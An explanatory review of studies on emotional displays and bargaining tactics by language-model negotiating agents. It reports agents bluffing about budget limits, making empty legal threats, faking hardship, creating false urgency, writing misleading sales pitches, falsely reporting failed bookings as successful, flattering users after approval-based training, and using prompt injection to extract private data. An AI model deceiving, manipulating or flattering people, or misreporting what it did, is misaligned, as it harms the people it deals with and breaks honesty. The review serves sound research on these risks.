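The largest test of fixed emotions comes from Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*. They assigned a buyer agent and a seller agent one of six settings each: anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or neutral, which meant no emotional instruction at all. All 36 combinations haggled over 350 real products, from $6 groceries to a $12.5 million property, with the same language model on both sides. The researchers repeated this with five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (None of the five was among the best available when the paper appeared in August 2026.)

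The seller knew the wholesale cost and had to stay above it. The buyer had a secret budget and chose after each offer whether to accept, reject or continue. In half the negotiations, the budget was 20% above the list price. In the other half, it was 20% below the wholesale cost, so no deal could satisfy both sides' rules and the buyer was right to reject.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer rejected | Ran out of turns | Average discount in a deal |
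|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 55.7% | 31.2% | 8.0% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 10.0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 17.4% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

These deal rates understate the buyers' success because they include the half of negotiations where a deal was impossible. Happy buyers may have closed as many as 58% of the possible deals, and neutral buyers as many as 31%.

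Fearful buyers got the biggest discounts but hardly ever closed a deal. Multiplying each model's deal rate by its average discount gives a saving per negotiation of about 2.9% of the list price for happy buyers, 1.4% for neutral buyers and 0.6% for fearful buyers. A developer who scored only closed deals would therefore pick fear, even though happiness saved more across all negotiations.

The emotional instructions read oddly, as if the researchers had written them for sellers. Anger meant "resist aggressive discount requests" and fear meant "protect margins cautiously", but a buyer has no margins to protect. The mismatch doesn't seem to have mattered much. When Luca and colleagues cut the descriptions and kept only the emotion's name, angry buyers still closed only 0.4% of negotiations, while happy buyers closed 28.9%.

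### Anger from a buyer that really leaves

The anger in this experiment was largely backed by a readiness to leave. Angry buyers rejected 87% of the time, compared with 57% for neutral buyers. The impossible budgets can't explain this. In the half of negotiations where a deal was possible, buyers had budgets above the list price, yet angry buyers still rejected at least 74% of the time, even if every angry negotiation that didn't end in rejection came from that half.

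Their anger did move the sellers, who cut prices nearly three times as fast per round for angry buyers as for happy ones. The angry buyers then turned the lower prices down. (Their negotiations were also less than half as long. If sellers make their biggest cuts early, this alone would make the cuts look faster.)

A threat to leave is useful when the buyer will go if the seller refuses and stay if the seller gives in. These buyers mostly met only the first condition. A buyer with $600 to spend who storms out after the seller drops the price of a laptop from $500 to $420 has made a credible threat but goes without a laptop they could afford.

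The experiment provides less evidence about how a display affects the other side, because the instruction to be angry changed the buyer's decisions as well as its words, and the buyer made the final decision. In the Amsterdam experiments, the scripted buyer changed only its display.

The sellers' emotions in *Deal Me Maybe* come a little closer to such a test, because sellers couldn't accept or reject offers. The deal rate was 12.3% with a neutral seller, 5.9% with an angry one and 18.0% with a surprised one. But the emotions also changed the sellers' prices, so this isn't a clean test either.

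### How EvoEmo breeds a sequence of emotions

*EvoEmo*, from a group led by Yunbo Long at the University of Cambridge, searches for a good order in which to show several emotions during a negotiation, since keeping one mood throughout is a crude tactic. The options are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral.

The core of an EvoEmo policy is a seven-by-seven table. Each row is an emotion the buyer has just shown, each column is one it might show next, and each entry is the probability that the second follows the first. If the sadness row has 0.6 under sadness and 0.3 under happiness, the buyer follows a sad message with another sad one 60% of the time and with a happy one 30% of the time. The program draws the next emotion from the table and adds a line such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt. The language model then writes the message.

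This draw doesn't depend on the seller's last reply or the current price, so the search can find a sequence such as "sad, sad, then happy" but not a rule such as "sad if the seller sounds kind". The language model can still fit its wording to the conversation.

Each negotiation earns the buyer a reward. If there is no deal, it is 0. Otherwise it is

R = α × *b* / (1 + log *e*)

Here *b* is the share of the gap between the list price and the seller's cost that the buyer has won, *e* is the number of turns, and α is a fixed weight. For the $500 laptop with a cost of $400, a deal at $440 makes *b* 0.6. If α is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the reward for that deal is 0.23 after five turns and 0.18 after ten. The reward for a deal at $420 after ten turns is 0.24. Like Liu and colleagues' reward, this one does not depend on honesty.

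The search starts with 20 policies containing random emotion sequences and runs for five generations. Each generation has the same steps:

1. **Evaluation.** Every policy negotiates and receives its reward.
2. **Selection.** The best quarter survive unchanged. The program picks parents for the rest, with a probability proportional to exp(R/λ), where a smaller λ favours the top scorers more strongly.
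3. **Crossover.** The program usually cuts two parents' emotion sequences at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. "Neutral, sad, sad, happy" and "angry, angry, neutral, neutral" can produce "neutral, sad, neutral, neutral".
4. **Mutation.** The program replaces some emotions with random ones.
5. **Update.** It counts how often each emotion follows each other one in the new sequences, and moves the table part of the way towards those counts.

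For example, suppose that the table gives sadness a one in seven chance of following neutral, and that sadness follows neutral in 6 of 10 cases in the new sequences. The program adds 0.1 to the count for each of the seven emotions, so that no change of emotion becomes impossible. This gives 6.1/10.7, or 0.57. It then takes 70% of the old value and 30% of the new one:

0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.27

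The chance of turning sad after a neutral message has almost doubled in one generation.

The researchers tested EvoEmo on 20 listings from a collection of Craigslist negotiations. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 played buyers and sellers in all nine pairings.

| Generations of search | Buyer's savings | Negotiations ending in a deal | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
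| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

The paper defines savings in one place as a share of the list price and in another as a share of the gap between list price and cost. Only the second definition makes sense for the laptop, where savings of 41.7% would be about $42. Under the first, the laptop would sell for $292, far below the seller's cost.

These gains may not carry over to other sellers, because the researchers tested the buyers against the same sellers that the search had used. They compared EvoEmo with buyers that had no emotional prompt or one fixed emotion, but not with buyers that switched emotions at random, so some of the benefit may come from variety rather than a well-chosen order. In a separate test, policies with rigid emotional patterns saved 18.1%, while the most variable ones saved 41.5%.

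### Can a buyer that never leaves make a backed threat?

EvoEmo's buyers had a success rate near 100%, so they almost never left without a deal. This alone doesn't show that they were unwilling to leave, because a believable threat seldom has to be carried out. If every seller gives in, even a buyer who would have left ends up buying the laptop. Only cases in which the seller refused can show whether the displays were backed by a willingness to leave.

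The published transcripts contain several cases of buyers saying they can't pay more and then paying more. One buyer offers $60 for a chandelier listed at $120 and says, with a heavy sigh, "It's all I can afford". When the seller refuses, the buyer offers $85, saying this would mean skipping meals. It finally pays $100, which is below the $108 target price in its instructions. Another buyer says that $2,000 is all it has left after medical bills, and then pays $2,500 for the car.

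Both pleas implied that the buyer couldn't pay more, but both buyers paid more when the seller held out. The displays didn't reflect a real limit, and EvoEmo's reward favours such bluffs, as would a reward based on price alone.

A handful of transcripts can't show how often this happens, and EvoEmo does not report how often buyers left after each emotion when the seller held firm.

In the transcripts, these sellers also behave very little like people. In the chandelier sale, the buyer proposes $96, the seller accepts an offer of $100 that the buyer never made, and the buyer thanks it through tears. In a failed bicycle sale, the seller turns down $600 and makes a final offer of $500, and the buyer replies that it is relieved they could agree on $600.

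### The claim that manipulation emerged

*EvoEmo* also reports that seller agents learned manipulative tactics through its optimisation. One seller threatens to raise the price unless the buyer commits within five rounds. Others offer a good price only to "immediate decision-makers", or make false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it.

However, EvoEmo's search optimised only the buyers, so it can't have taught the sellers to create false urgency. The sellers were ordinary language models instructed to get the highest possible price and promised a commission of 10% of the profit. It is still worrying that models with only a sales goal did this.

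The buyers did go through the search, but their prompt already told them to "use emotional tactics to influence seller". A buyer that sobs about its medical bills is following that instruction, though it could have learned through the search when to sob. To show that manipulation emerged, the researchers would need to count buyers' false or manipulative statements in each generation and find an increase, but they report no such counts.

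EvoEmo's explanation is that the reward gives the agent a motive to manipulate, the language model gives it the ability, and a long conversation gives it the opportunity. This is plausible, and Williams and colleagues found that manipulation emerged from training on simulated users' feedback. But EvoEmo's examples aren't evidence for this explanation.

The sellers may also not have been fully neutral. They were supposed to have no emotional prompt, but the published seller prompt has a slot for a "primary emotional state", and several sellers sigh and grieve over their goods.

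### Why anger helped in one study and failed in the other

In EvoEmo's comparisons, a buyer that stayed angry or disgusted throughout often saved more than one with no emotional prompt, but the effect depended on the seller's model. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded to anger and disgust but not to sadness and fear. DeepSeek sellers were more susceptible to sadness and fear, and Gemini sellers barely reacted to any fixed emotion. In *Deal Me Maybe*, by contrast, anger almost guaranteed no deal.

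The two studies agree more than these results suggest. Sellers in both tended to concede to angry buyers, and EvoEmo also found that negative emotions made negotiations more likely to break down. The studies differ mainly in whether the angry buyer stayed long enough to get the discount.

The prompts probably explain much of this. EvoEmo's buyer prompt describes emotion as a tactic, and both the buyer's and seller's prompts advise them to strongly consider accepting once they are within $10 of each other. EvoEmo's referee, another language model, has instructions to declare a breakdown only after five or more rounds without compromise. Luca and colleagues instead gave the buyer an angry persona to maintain throughout the conversation, and a single rejection ended the negotiation. A model imitating an angry shopper may well walk out because that is how angry shoppers behave in its training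 text.

The models and budgets also differed, so this explanation is a guess until someone runs both prompts on the same models. If it is right, an operator can turn backed anger into unbacked anger by changing a few lines of the prompt, and the seller would see much the same angry message either way.

### A creditor that learned to be sad

Much of the same group turned from buyers to debt collection in *EmoDebt* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A creditor agent and a debtor agent bargained over how many days the debtor would get to repay the debt. GPT-5 wrote the 100 fictional cases. The creditor again had a seven-by-seven table of emotions, initially based on psychological research on how people's emotions usually follow one another.

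EmoDebt improves the table by *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding good settings when each test uses a lot of resources. A statistical model uses the results from the tables tried so far to estimate how well an untried one would do, and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then picks the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the best table so far.

Suppose the best score so far is −10. Candidate A would certainly score −9, an improvement of 1. Candidate B is equally likely to score −5 or −15. Its average score is also −10, but the program can discard it if it scores −15, so its expected improvement is 2.5 and the program tries B.

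The reward penalises long repayment periods and long conversations, and it penalises failure most. (The printed formula divides by the number of days where the description in words multiplies, and would reward slow repayment if taken literally.)

With GPT-4o-mini as the creditor and GPT-5-mini as the debtor, the share of negotiations ending in agreement rose from 83.8% to 95.9%. The agreed repayment period fell from 10.4 times the creditor's target to 1.4 times. For a creditor with a 20-day target, that is a drop from 208 days to 28.

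The results table shows agreement rising by 11 to 17 percentage points across the four pairings of models. The text of the paper gives lower starting figures for two of the pairings than the table does, which makes the gains look larger. The improvements it calls averages are those of the best pairings.

Before the program optimised it, the emotional table followed ordinary human patterns of emotion and gave the creditor no advantage when GPT-4o-mini played both sides. A creditor using this starting table reached agreement slightly less often than one with no emotional prompt, and at 10.2 times its target instead of 8.3 times.

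Optimisation changed the tables considerably. In the pairing of GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini, the chance of turning sad after a neutral message rose from 15% to 96%. The researchers suggest that this might draw sympathy. A human debtor, however, may have little sympathy for a creditor's software.

Long and colleagues cite a study by Liao and colleagues of real debt collection calls, in which evoking happiness or fear shortened repayment times and provoking anger hindered repayment. That study provides no evidence that creditors benefit from displaying sadness.

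The paper presents EmoDebt as a defence against debtor agents that fake distress. But the debtors in its main results had no emotional instructions, so those results don't test the defence.

### Learning which emotion to show and how to word it

EvoEmo and EmoDebt choose an emotion and leave the wording to an unchanged language model. In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained both the choice of emotion and the wording. They first had two copies of a large model, Qwen3.5-Plus, negotiate 8,000 times in each of four settings: debt collection, disaster rescue, surgery scheduling and a student's bedtime. One side received emotions at random from a list of 28, including embarrassment, curiosity and remorse.

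A selector then learned from these recordings which emotion tended to lead to good results at each point in a conversation. The weight it gives an emotion grows exponentially with how much better than average that emotion did. Unlike EvoEmo's table, it uses the state of the dialogue, so it can respond to what the other side does. Its reward includes +2 for an agreement, −2 for a breakdown, and credit when the other side concedes more than the agent does.

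A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, learned to word the messages. It was first trained to imitate the best quarter of the recorded messages. Further training then favoured messages that another language model had rated highly on a scale out of ten.

The marking instructions for debt collection call closing the deal "the primary objective" and deduct marks for "empty threats the debtor recognizes". The deduction doesn't apply to empty threats that the debtor believes.

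In one of the paper's examples of what such training can produce, the creditor angrily demands payment within 24 days and threatens to escalate the legal matter "without further warning" otherwise. When the debtor asks for 152 days, the creditor gives another warning instead of escalating, writing that it is "genuinely confused" by this proposal when legal escalation is "already imminent". The debtor then agrees to 24 days.

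The agent had nothing to back up its threat when the debtor first tested it. It could not have carried out any legal threat in these simulations, because it had no way to start legal proceedings. It could only keep talking until the negotiation succeeded, failed or ran out of turns. If a company used the agent on real debts, the same statement might be true or false depending on the company's practice, and training would have given the agent no reason to find out which.

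The researchers estimate that the language-model calls behind the main pipeline cost only about $45, and their experiments took 42 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards. They have published the code and warn against using the method to manipulate people.

### Whether the emotions did the work

To test whether emotion mattered, Long and colleagues trained a version of the small model without emotional instructions. The scores below show how far the agent moved the other side from its opening position towards the agent's target. Reaching the target scores 100, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

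| Setting | Small model before training | Trained without emotion | Trained with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collection | 8.8 | 38.4 | 72.2 |
| Disaster rescue | 37.9 | 64.2 | 30.0 |
| Surgery scheduling | 40.3 | 23.7 | 45.0 |
| Student's bedtime | 15.0 | 45.9 | 52.6 |

In debt collection, removing the emotions nearly halved the score, mostly because agreements fell from 90% to 50%. In disaster rescue, removing them more than doubled the score. Each score comes from only 20 test cases with widely varying results, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The two large differences are about equally well supported.

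The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the version without emotion. It learned from the same recordings, in which the messages followed emotional instructions, but it wasn't given those instructions. It had to imitate anger in one message and embarrassment in the next with nothing to indicate why they differed. A fairer comparison would use a version trained on negotiations conducted in a neutral tone.

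Choosing the right emotion may also matter less than displaying any emotion at all. In debt collection, the large model scored 5.0 with no emotional instructions and 40.6 with emotions drawn at random, which closed about half the gap to the fully trained agent's 72.2. The random emotions may simply have made the model less accommodating. In the other three settings, it scored slightly lower with random emotions than with no emotional instructions.

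The debt agent's performance depended heavily on its opponent. It scored 68.9 against two large models it had never faced, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Against a model with 3 billion weights, it scored 13.3, below the 18.0 it scored before training. Its skills also transferred poorly between settings. When it negotiated a student's bedtime, it scored 9.8, compared with 45.9 for the large model with no emotional instructions.

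*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes another system, which gives further reason for caution about the large gains in debt collection. The system chooses emotions during the negotiation by combining recommendations from three programs. One uses game theory, one learns by trial and error, and one estimates which emotion would be psychologically plausible. The system gives more weight to the programs that have been more reliable.

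On the same collection of fictional debts, with GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the emotional guidance raised the rate of agreement from 90% to 100% but barely changed the terms. The agent with this guidance had an outcome score of 14.8, compared with 14.5 for an agent without any, and the margins of error ran from about 10 to 20 for both.

In surgery scheduling, the agent without guidance reached agreement in 86% of cases. The rate fell to 77% when Long and colleagues prompted the agent to choose emotions for itself, and it fell to between 40% and 46% when the agent followed any one of the three advisers alone. With the full system, the rate was 84%.

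## Experiments in which agents are rewarded for results alone

In the closest tests of whether training on results produces emotional displays, researchers rewarded agents almost entirely for the price they got. These agents learned to open with extreme offers and hold out, and in the published examples they lied about their limits. None of the studies measured how emotional the agents' messages became.

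### A buyer that learned to open at $10

Liu and colleagues trained a buyer with 30 billion weights against an untrained copy of the same model playing the seller. Training ran for 60 rounds of 512 negotiations, and the buyer could send up to six messages per negotiation. Its reward was its share of the gap between its own budget and the seller's cost. In some negotiations the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so any deal earned a negative score and leaving earned zero. The researchers set no penalty for drifting from the original model, so the buyer was free to change how it talked.

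Before training, the buyer's opening offers were close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds, it learned to open much lower. Between rounds 12 and 20, it opened so low that the seller kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers a little, and more deals closed. After round 30 it lowered them again, but this time about 90% of the possible deals still closed.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals closed | Share of the gap won per deal |
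|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| After training | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to "sophisticated" persuasion because the buyer could make lower offers without losing deals and conversations grew longer. But they didn't classify the messages or test a buyer that could send only numbers. They also report in an appendix that, where a deal was possible, conversations ended up shorter than during the deadlock, which fits less well with a buyer gradually persuading sellers.

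### What the buyer wrote

The paper prints two negotiations over a bottle of men's cologne, one from before training and one from after. The list price was $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24.

The untrained buyer offered $50, and the seller asked for $60. The buyer then offered $56 and truthfully said that this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer earned nothing.

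The trained buyer offered $10 and wrote that it was "really tight on budget". The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer tried $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer then offered $30, adding "I can go no higher", and the seller took it. The reward was

R = (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 0.79

The buyer's statement "I can go no higher" was false. In its private reasoning for the same turn, it noted that $35 was still under its budget and therefore "viable". As with the empty threats over the laptop, the reward favours bluffing, because the buyer would still have earned 0.64 by paying $35 and nothing by leaving.

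The remark about a tight budget is closer to an emotional appeal, because it invites sympathy. But the buyer expresses no distress, and it may have copied the line from its instructions, which contained a sample message with the words "I'm tight on budget" and a request for a price of $10. Training may have made the buyer more likely to use the sample, though two transcripts aren't enough to establish that.

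It is also unclear how much either sentence affected the price. The seller had already named $30 in its first reply, so the false limit two messages later only brought it back to that price. Most of the drop from $70 came right after the $10 offer and the remark about the budget. To separate the effect of the words from that of the offers, researchers could make the same offers without the words.

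The seller, which nobody had trained to bargain, also bluffed, saying it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. A model can therefore lie about its limits without training on results, though in this pair of transcripts the buyer did so only after training.

The published attempts at persuasion thus include some false claims but little emotion. One reason for the lack of emotion may be the prompt, which told both sides to "speak concisely and cut to the chase" and so left a buyer little room to sound hurt.

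### Sellers that beg and sellers that insult

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained buyer against sellers instructed to act emotionally. One had to beg in desperate, melancholy language, another had to insult and threaten the buyer, and a third had to be stubborn.

| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4's reward as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No set manner | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
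| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 or 0.23 |
| Stubborn | 0.12 | 0.00 or 0.03 |

(The main text and the appendix give different figures for GPT-5.4 in the last two rows. Some of the trained buyer's results don't fit together either. Against the begging seller, it reportedly closed 77% of deals and won 70% of the gap in each, which would make its reward at most 0.54.)

According to the paper, general-purpose models show "artificial empathy" towards the begging seller. But GPT-5.4 did almost as well against that seller as against one with no set manner. A seller trained against buyers like GPT-5.4 would therefore get little reward for pleading.

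Both buyers paid more to the insulting seller, but the insults may not be the reason, because a model that plays an aggressive character may also refuse more offers. *Deal Me Maybe* has the same problem, since the instructions given to its angry buyers changed their decisions as well as their words.

### A seller with three buyers

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* reverses the roles. A seller agent dealt privately with three buyers who had different budgets. It could send seven messages in all and no more than three to any one buyer. The buyers were copies of a buyer that had already learned from prices in Liu and colleagues' experiment. For a completed deal, the seller earned

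R = (P − C) / (L − C), up to a maximum of 1,

where P is the final price, C the seller's cost and L the list price. No deal earned 0, and an offer to sell below cost earned −1.

The seller first learned not to sell at a loss, then to close more deals. After about 30 of the 72 training steps, it started holding out for high prices and identifying the buyer with the most money. By the end, 99.5% of its deals were with the richest buyer. Its average reward was 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1.

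In the paper's example, the seller was offering a pushchair accessory with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. It told two buyers that it couldn't accept less than the list price. The first raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The seller's stated limit was therefore false, but it had expressed no emotion. The buyers were similarly unemotional, saying only that their low offers were "fair".

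So agents on both sides had learned from prices, and their published messages are short and flat in tone. A few transcripts can't rule out emotional displays in the unpublished messages. Researchers could settle this with fairly little effort by counting emotional displays in the logs from each stage of training.

### Is emotion needed to bargain well?

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of bargaining styles. Five models, none specially trained for the task, bargained with one another and with copies of themselves. Each of the 25 pairings covered the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

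OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others. It then made large concessions and finished with 77% of the gap in the deals it closed. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model and still closed 98% of the possible deals.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It conceded fastest and had the shortest negotiations, but it reached a deal in only 86% of them, the lowest share of the five. It won 24% of the gap in those deals.

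Aggressive openings, well-judged concessions and patience were therefore correlated with success, but the five models also differed in many other ways. All five had a prompt that recommended aggressive openings and pressure tactics. Bergemann and colleagues didn't measure the tone of the messages, so it isn't known whether o3 sounded angry.

Hard bargaining also hurt some counterparts. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, so at least one side had to lose from any deal. When o3 was the buyer, sellers agreed to sell at a loss in 5% of these cases, compared with 0.4% or less for every other buyer. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its cases against o3. An agent can evidently push a weaker model into a bad decision, whether or not emotion plays a part.

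Rewarding results doesn't always produce a tough negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, first to imitate another model's negotiations and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the share of the gap they won, though they usually closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then undid most of this. For example, the share won by the smaller of the two as a buyer rose from 22% to 41%, then fell to 20%.

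The researchers blame the reward. Its price component gave zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, which pushed the models towards closing deals. The models could also earn up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points for things like well-formed commands and consistent offers. Liu and colleagues' reward gave losses a negative score and didn't penalise drift, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why theirs succeeded.

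Together, these studies suggest that an agent can do very well with numbers and patience. Training can favour an emotional display only for what it adds to such tactics. Liu and colleagues' buyer already won 84% of the gap in its deals with the usual seller, so a display could have gained it at most the other 16%, or saved some of the few deals that failed. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the same buyer averaged only 0.41. Training an agent against a tougher seller like that would leave it much more to gain from emotional displays.

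People may be tougher in a different way, since a person who is offered $10 for a $70 bottle of cologne may stop replying. An agent that practised on people would have to learn to make its low offers less insulting, and an obvious way to do that is to show warmth.

### Warmth and dominance in a tournament

Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a competition that researchers at MIT ran in February 2025. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote, tested and refined prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job.

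Agents instructed to be warm and empathetic generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, though many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Aggressive agents sometimes got good terms when they reached a deal, but more of their negotiations ended without one. The happy buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* also closed far more deals than the angry ones.

This does concern emotional display, and it suggests that warmth can help an agent even when the other side is a program. But people chose the agents' tone, so the competition doesn't show that training on results would lead an agent to adopt a warm one. The organisers also judged agents partly on the impression they made and on how much value both sides gained, neither of which would count towards a reward based on price. Walsh doesn't say how large the advantage was.

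Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if it is treated badly. If he is right, an agent trained on price might learn to be charming to people who can leave and cold to people who can't. The bill collectors Sutton studied also varied their tone, but according to the debtor's mood.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, writing messages designed to make the other model reveal its private information. This technique has little to do with emotion. An agent trained against other models may learn to exploit weaknesses like this before it learns anything that works on a person.

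### Sales pitches that customers preferred

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* went further than the negotiation studies in checking how training affected honesty. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products. One method trained a model on the pitches that simulated customers chose, and the other also trained it to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

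The paper's summary says that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Its detailed results show that these two numbers come from different training methods:

| Model and training | Gain with simulated customers (points) | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, on choices | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, on choices and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
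| Qwen, on choices | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, on choices and comments | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

The correct pairs for Llama are 6.3 with 5.7%, and 5.9 with 14.0%. The relative rises also look large because misleading pitches were rare to begin with. Qwen's 57.1% rise means about five more misleading pitches per thousand.

Qwen's results don't fit well with the paper's claim that models become less honest as they become more successful, since its misleading pitches increased most while its sales hardly improved. The results were more consistent when El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, sex, education and income instead of by a short biography. Sales and misrepresentation then both rose for both models under both methods, though some of the increases in misrepresentation were smaller than the variation between runs.

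The misrepresentation could be mundane. The original pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. The model trained on choices praised its "high-quality materials", and the model trained on both choices and comments called it soft, flexible silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

People also tended to prefer the trained model's pitches. False claims can explain very little of this, because the comparisons covered 49 products and, at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's pitches would have been misleading. Something else must have made the rest more attractive. El and Zou didn't measure emotional tone in the pitches, so it could have been enthusiasm, but it could equally have been clearer writing or more detail.

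Their measure closest to emotion comes from a separate task, in which the models wrote campaign speeches for simulated voters. They used GPT-4o to identify charged populist language such as "take back" or "fight for the people". Qwen used such language in 26.7% of speeches before training on the voters' choices and in 30.0% afterward. Its use rose for both models, with both kinds of simulated audience. The increase is modest, and populist wording isn't the same as a display of anger, but it shows that training on results can make political language more heated without an instruction to do so.

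### Training on approval

An agent can also learn from whether users like its replies. Approval is a less direct result than a sale, but people often approve of replies that make them feel good, so rewarding approval may encourage emotional displays more than rewarding price does.

Williams and colleagues' 2024 experiment used simulated users and fairly small models. One model told a user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Others told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The study showed that training can teach a model which users to manipulate, but it measured harmful advice and deception, not displays of emotion.

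Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was so *sycophantic*, or eager to tell people what they wanted to hear, that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

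OpenAI wrote that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This is closer to emotional display than anything in the price experiments, because much of the problem was how warmly the model endorsed what users felt. The ratings used in training also came from real people. But they were only one of several training signals, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without them, so their exact contribution is uncertain.

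The company's checks didn't stop the release. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. An A/B test that measures whether people like a model will favour one that flatters them.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied the link between warmth and honesty by training five models directly on warmer replies and then testing their accuracy. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad.

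The experiment suggests that tone and truthfulness are hard to train separately. It doesn't show that rewarding results produces warmth, because the researchers chose the warmth themselves. But if an agent became warmer because warmth sold more laptops, it might also start agreeing with customers who were wrong about what they were buying, even though its reward never favoured false statements.

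## Whether emotional appeals by language models move people

An agent that practises on simulated counterparts can learn to sound hurt or frightened without anyone checking how people react. The negotiation experiments with human participants tested people's reactions, but mostly to fixed scripts and animated faces. In more recent studies, people have talked freely with language models that had secret instructions to influence them, or have said goodbye to a chatbot that tried to keep them talking. The results give some idea of how much an emotional appeal adds to the other things a model can say to influence someone.

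### A covert goal, with and without manipulative cues

The largest of these studies come from Google DeepMind. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the model Gemini 3 Pro and covering three subjects in each country. In the public policy experiments, people considered questions such as whether British police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but can leave people groggy and a gentler one that takes longer.

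Everyone first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over cards whose arguments favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The model's covert goal was to persuade the person to take a particular side, and the two chat groups differed only in the model's instructions. Under *explicit steering*, the instructions were to use manipulative cues to pursue the goal. Under *non-explicit steering*, the instructions included the goal but didn't mention the cues, and they prohibited the model from deceiving people or making things up.

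The researchers tracked eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- "othering and maligning", which means blaming or running down some other group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the person
- raising doubts about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Afterwards, people marked their view again and had chances to act on it. Some actions were free, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, while others cost money. People could donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group that shared their final view on the policy. In the finance experiments, they could stake a separate bonus of about a dollar on the investment mix they had just chosen. In the health experiments, they could swap some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that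 the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented.

Another language model counted the cues, but only in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. So the model sometimes used emotional pressure when it was given only a goal, though far less often than when it was instructed to.

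When a language model played the participant instead of a person, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants talk differently from real ones. A developer who counts cues only in simulated conversations could therefore misjudge how the model will treat customers.

The table shows how many people changed sides and how many put money behind their choice.

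| Outcome | One-sided cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

(The figures for changing sides include only people who started out against the side that the cards or the model favoured.)

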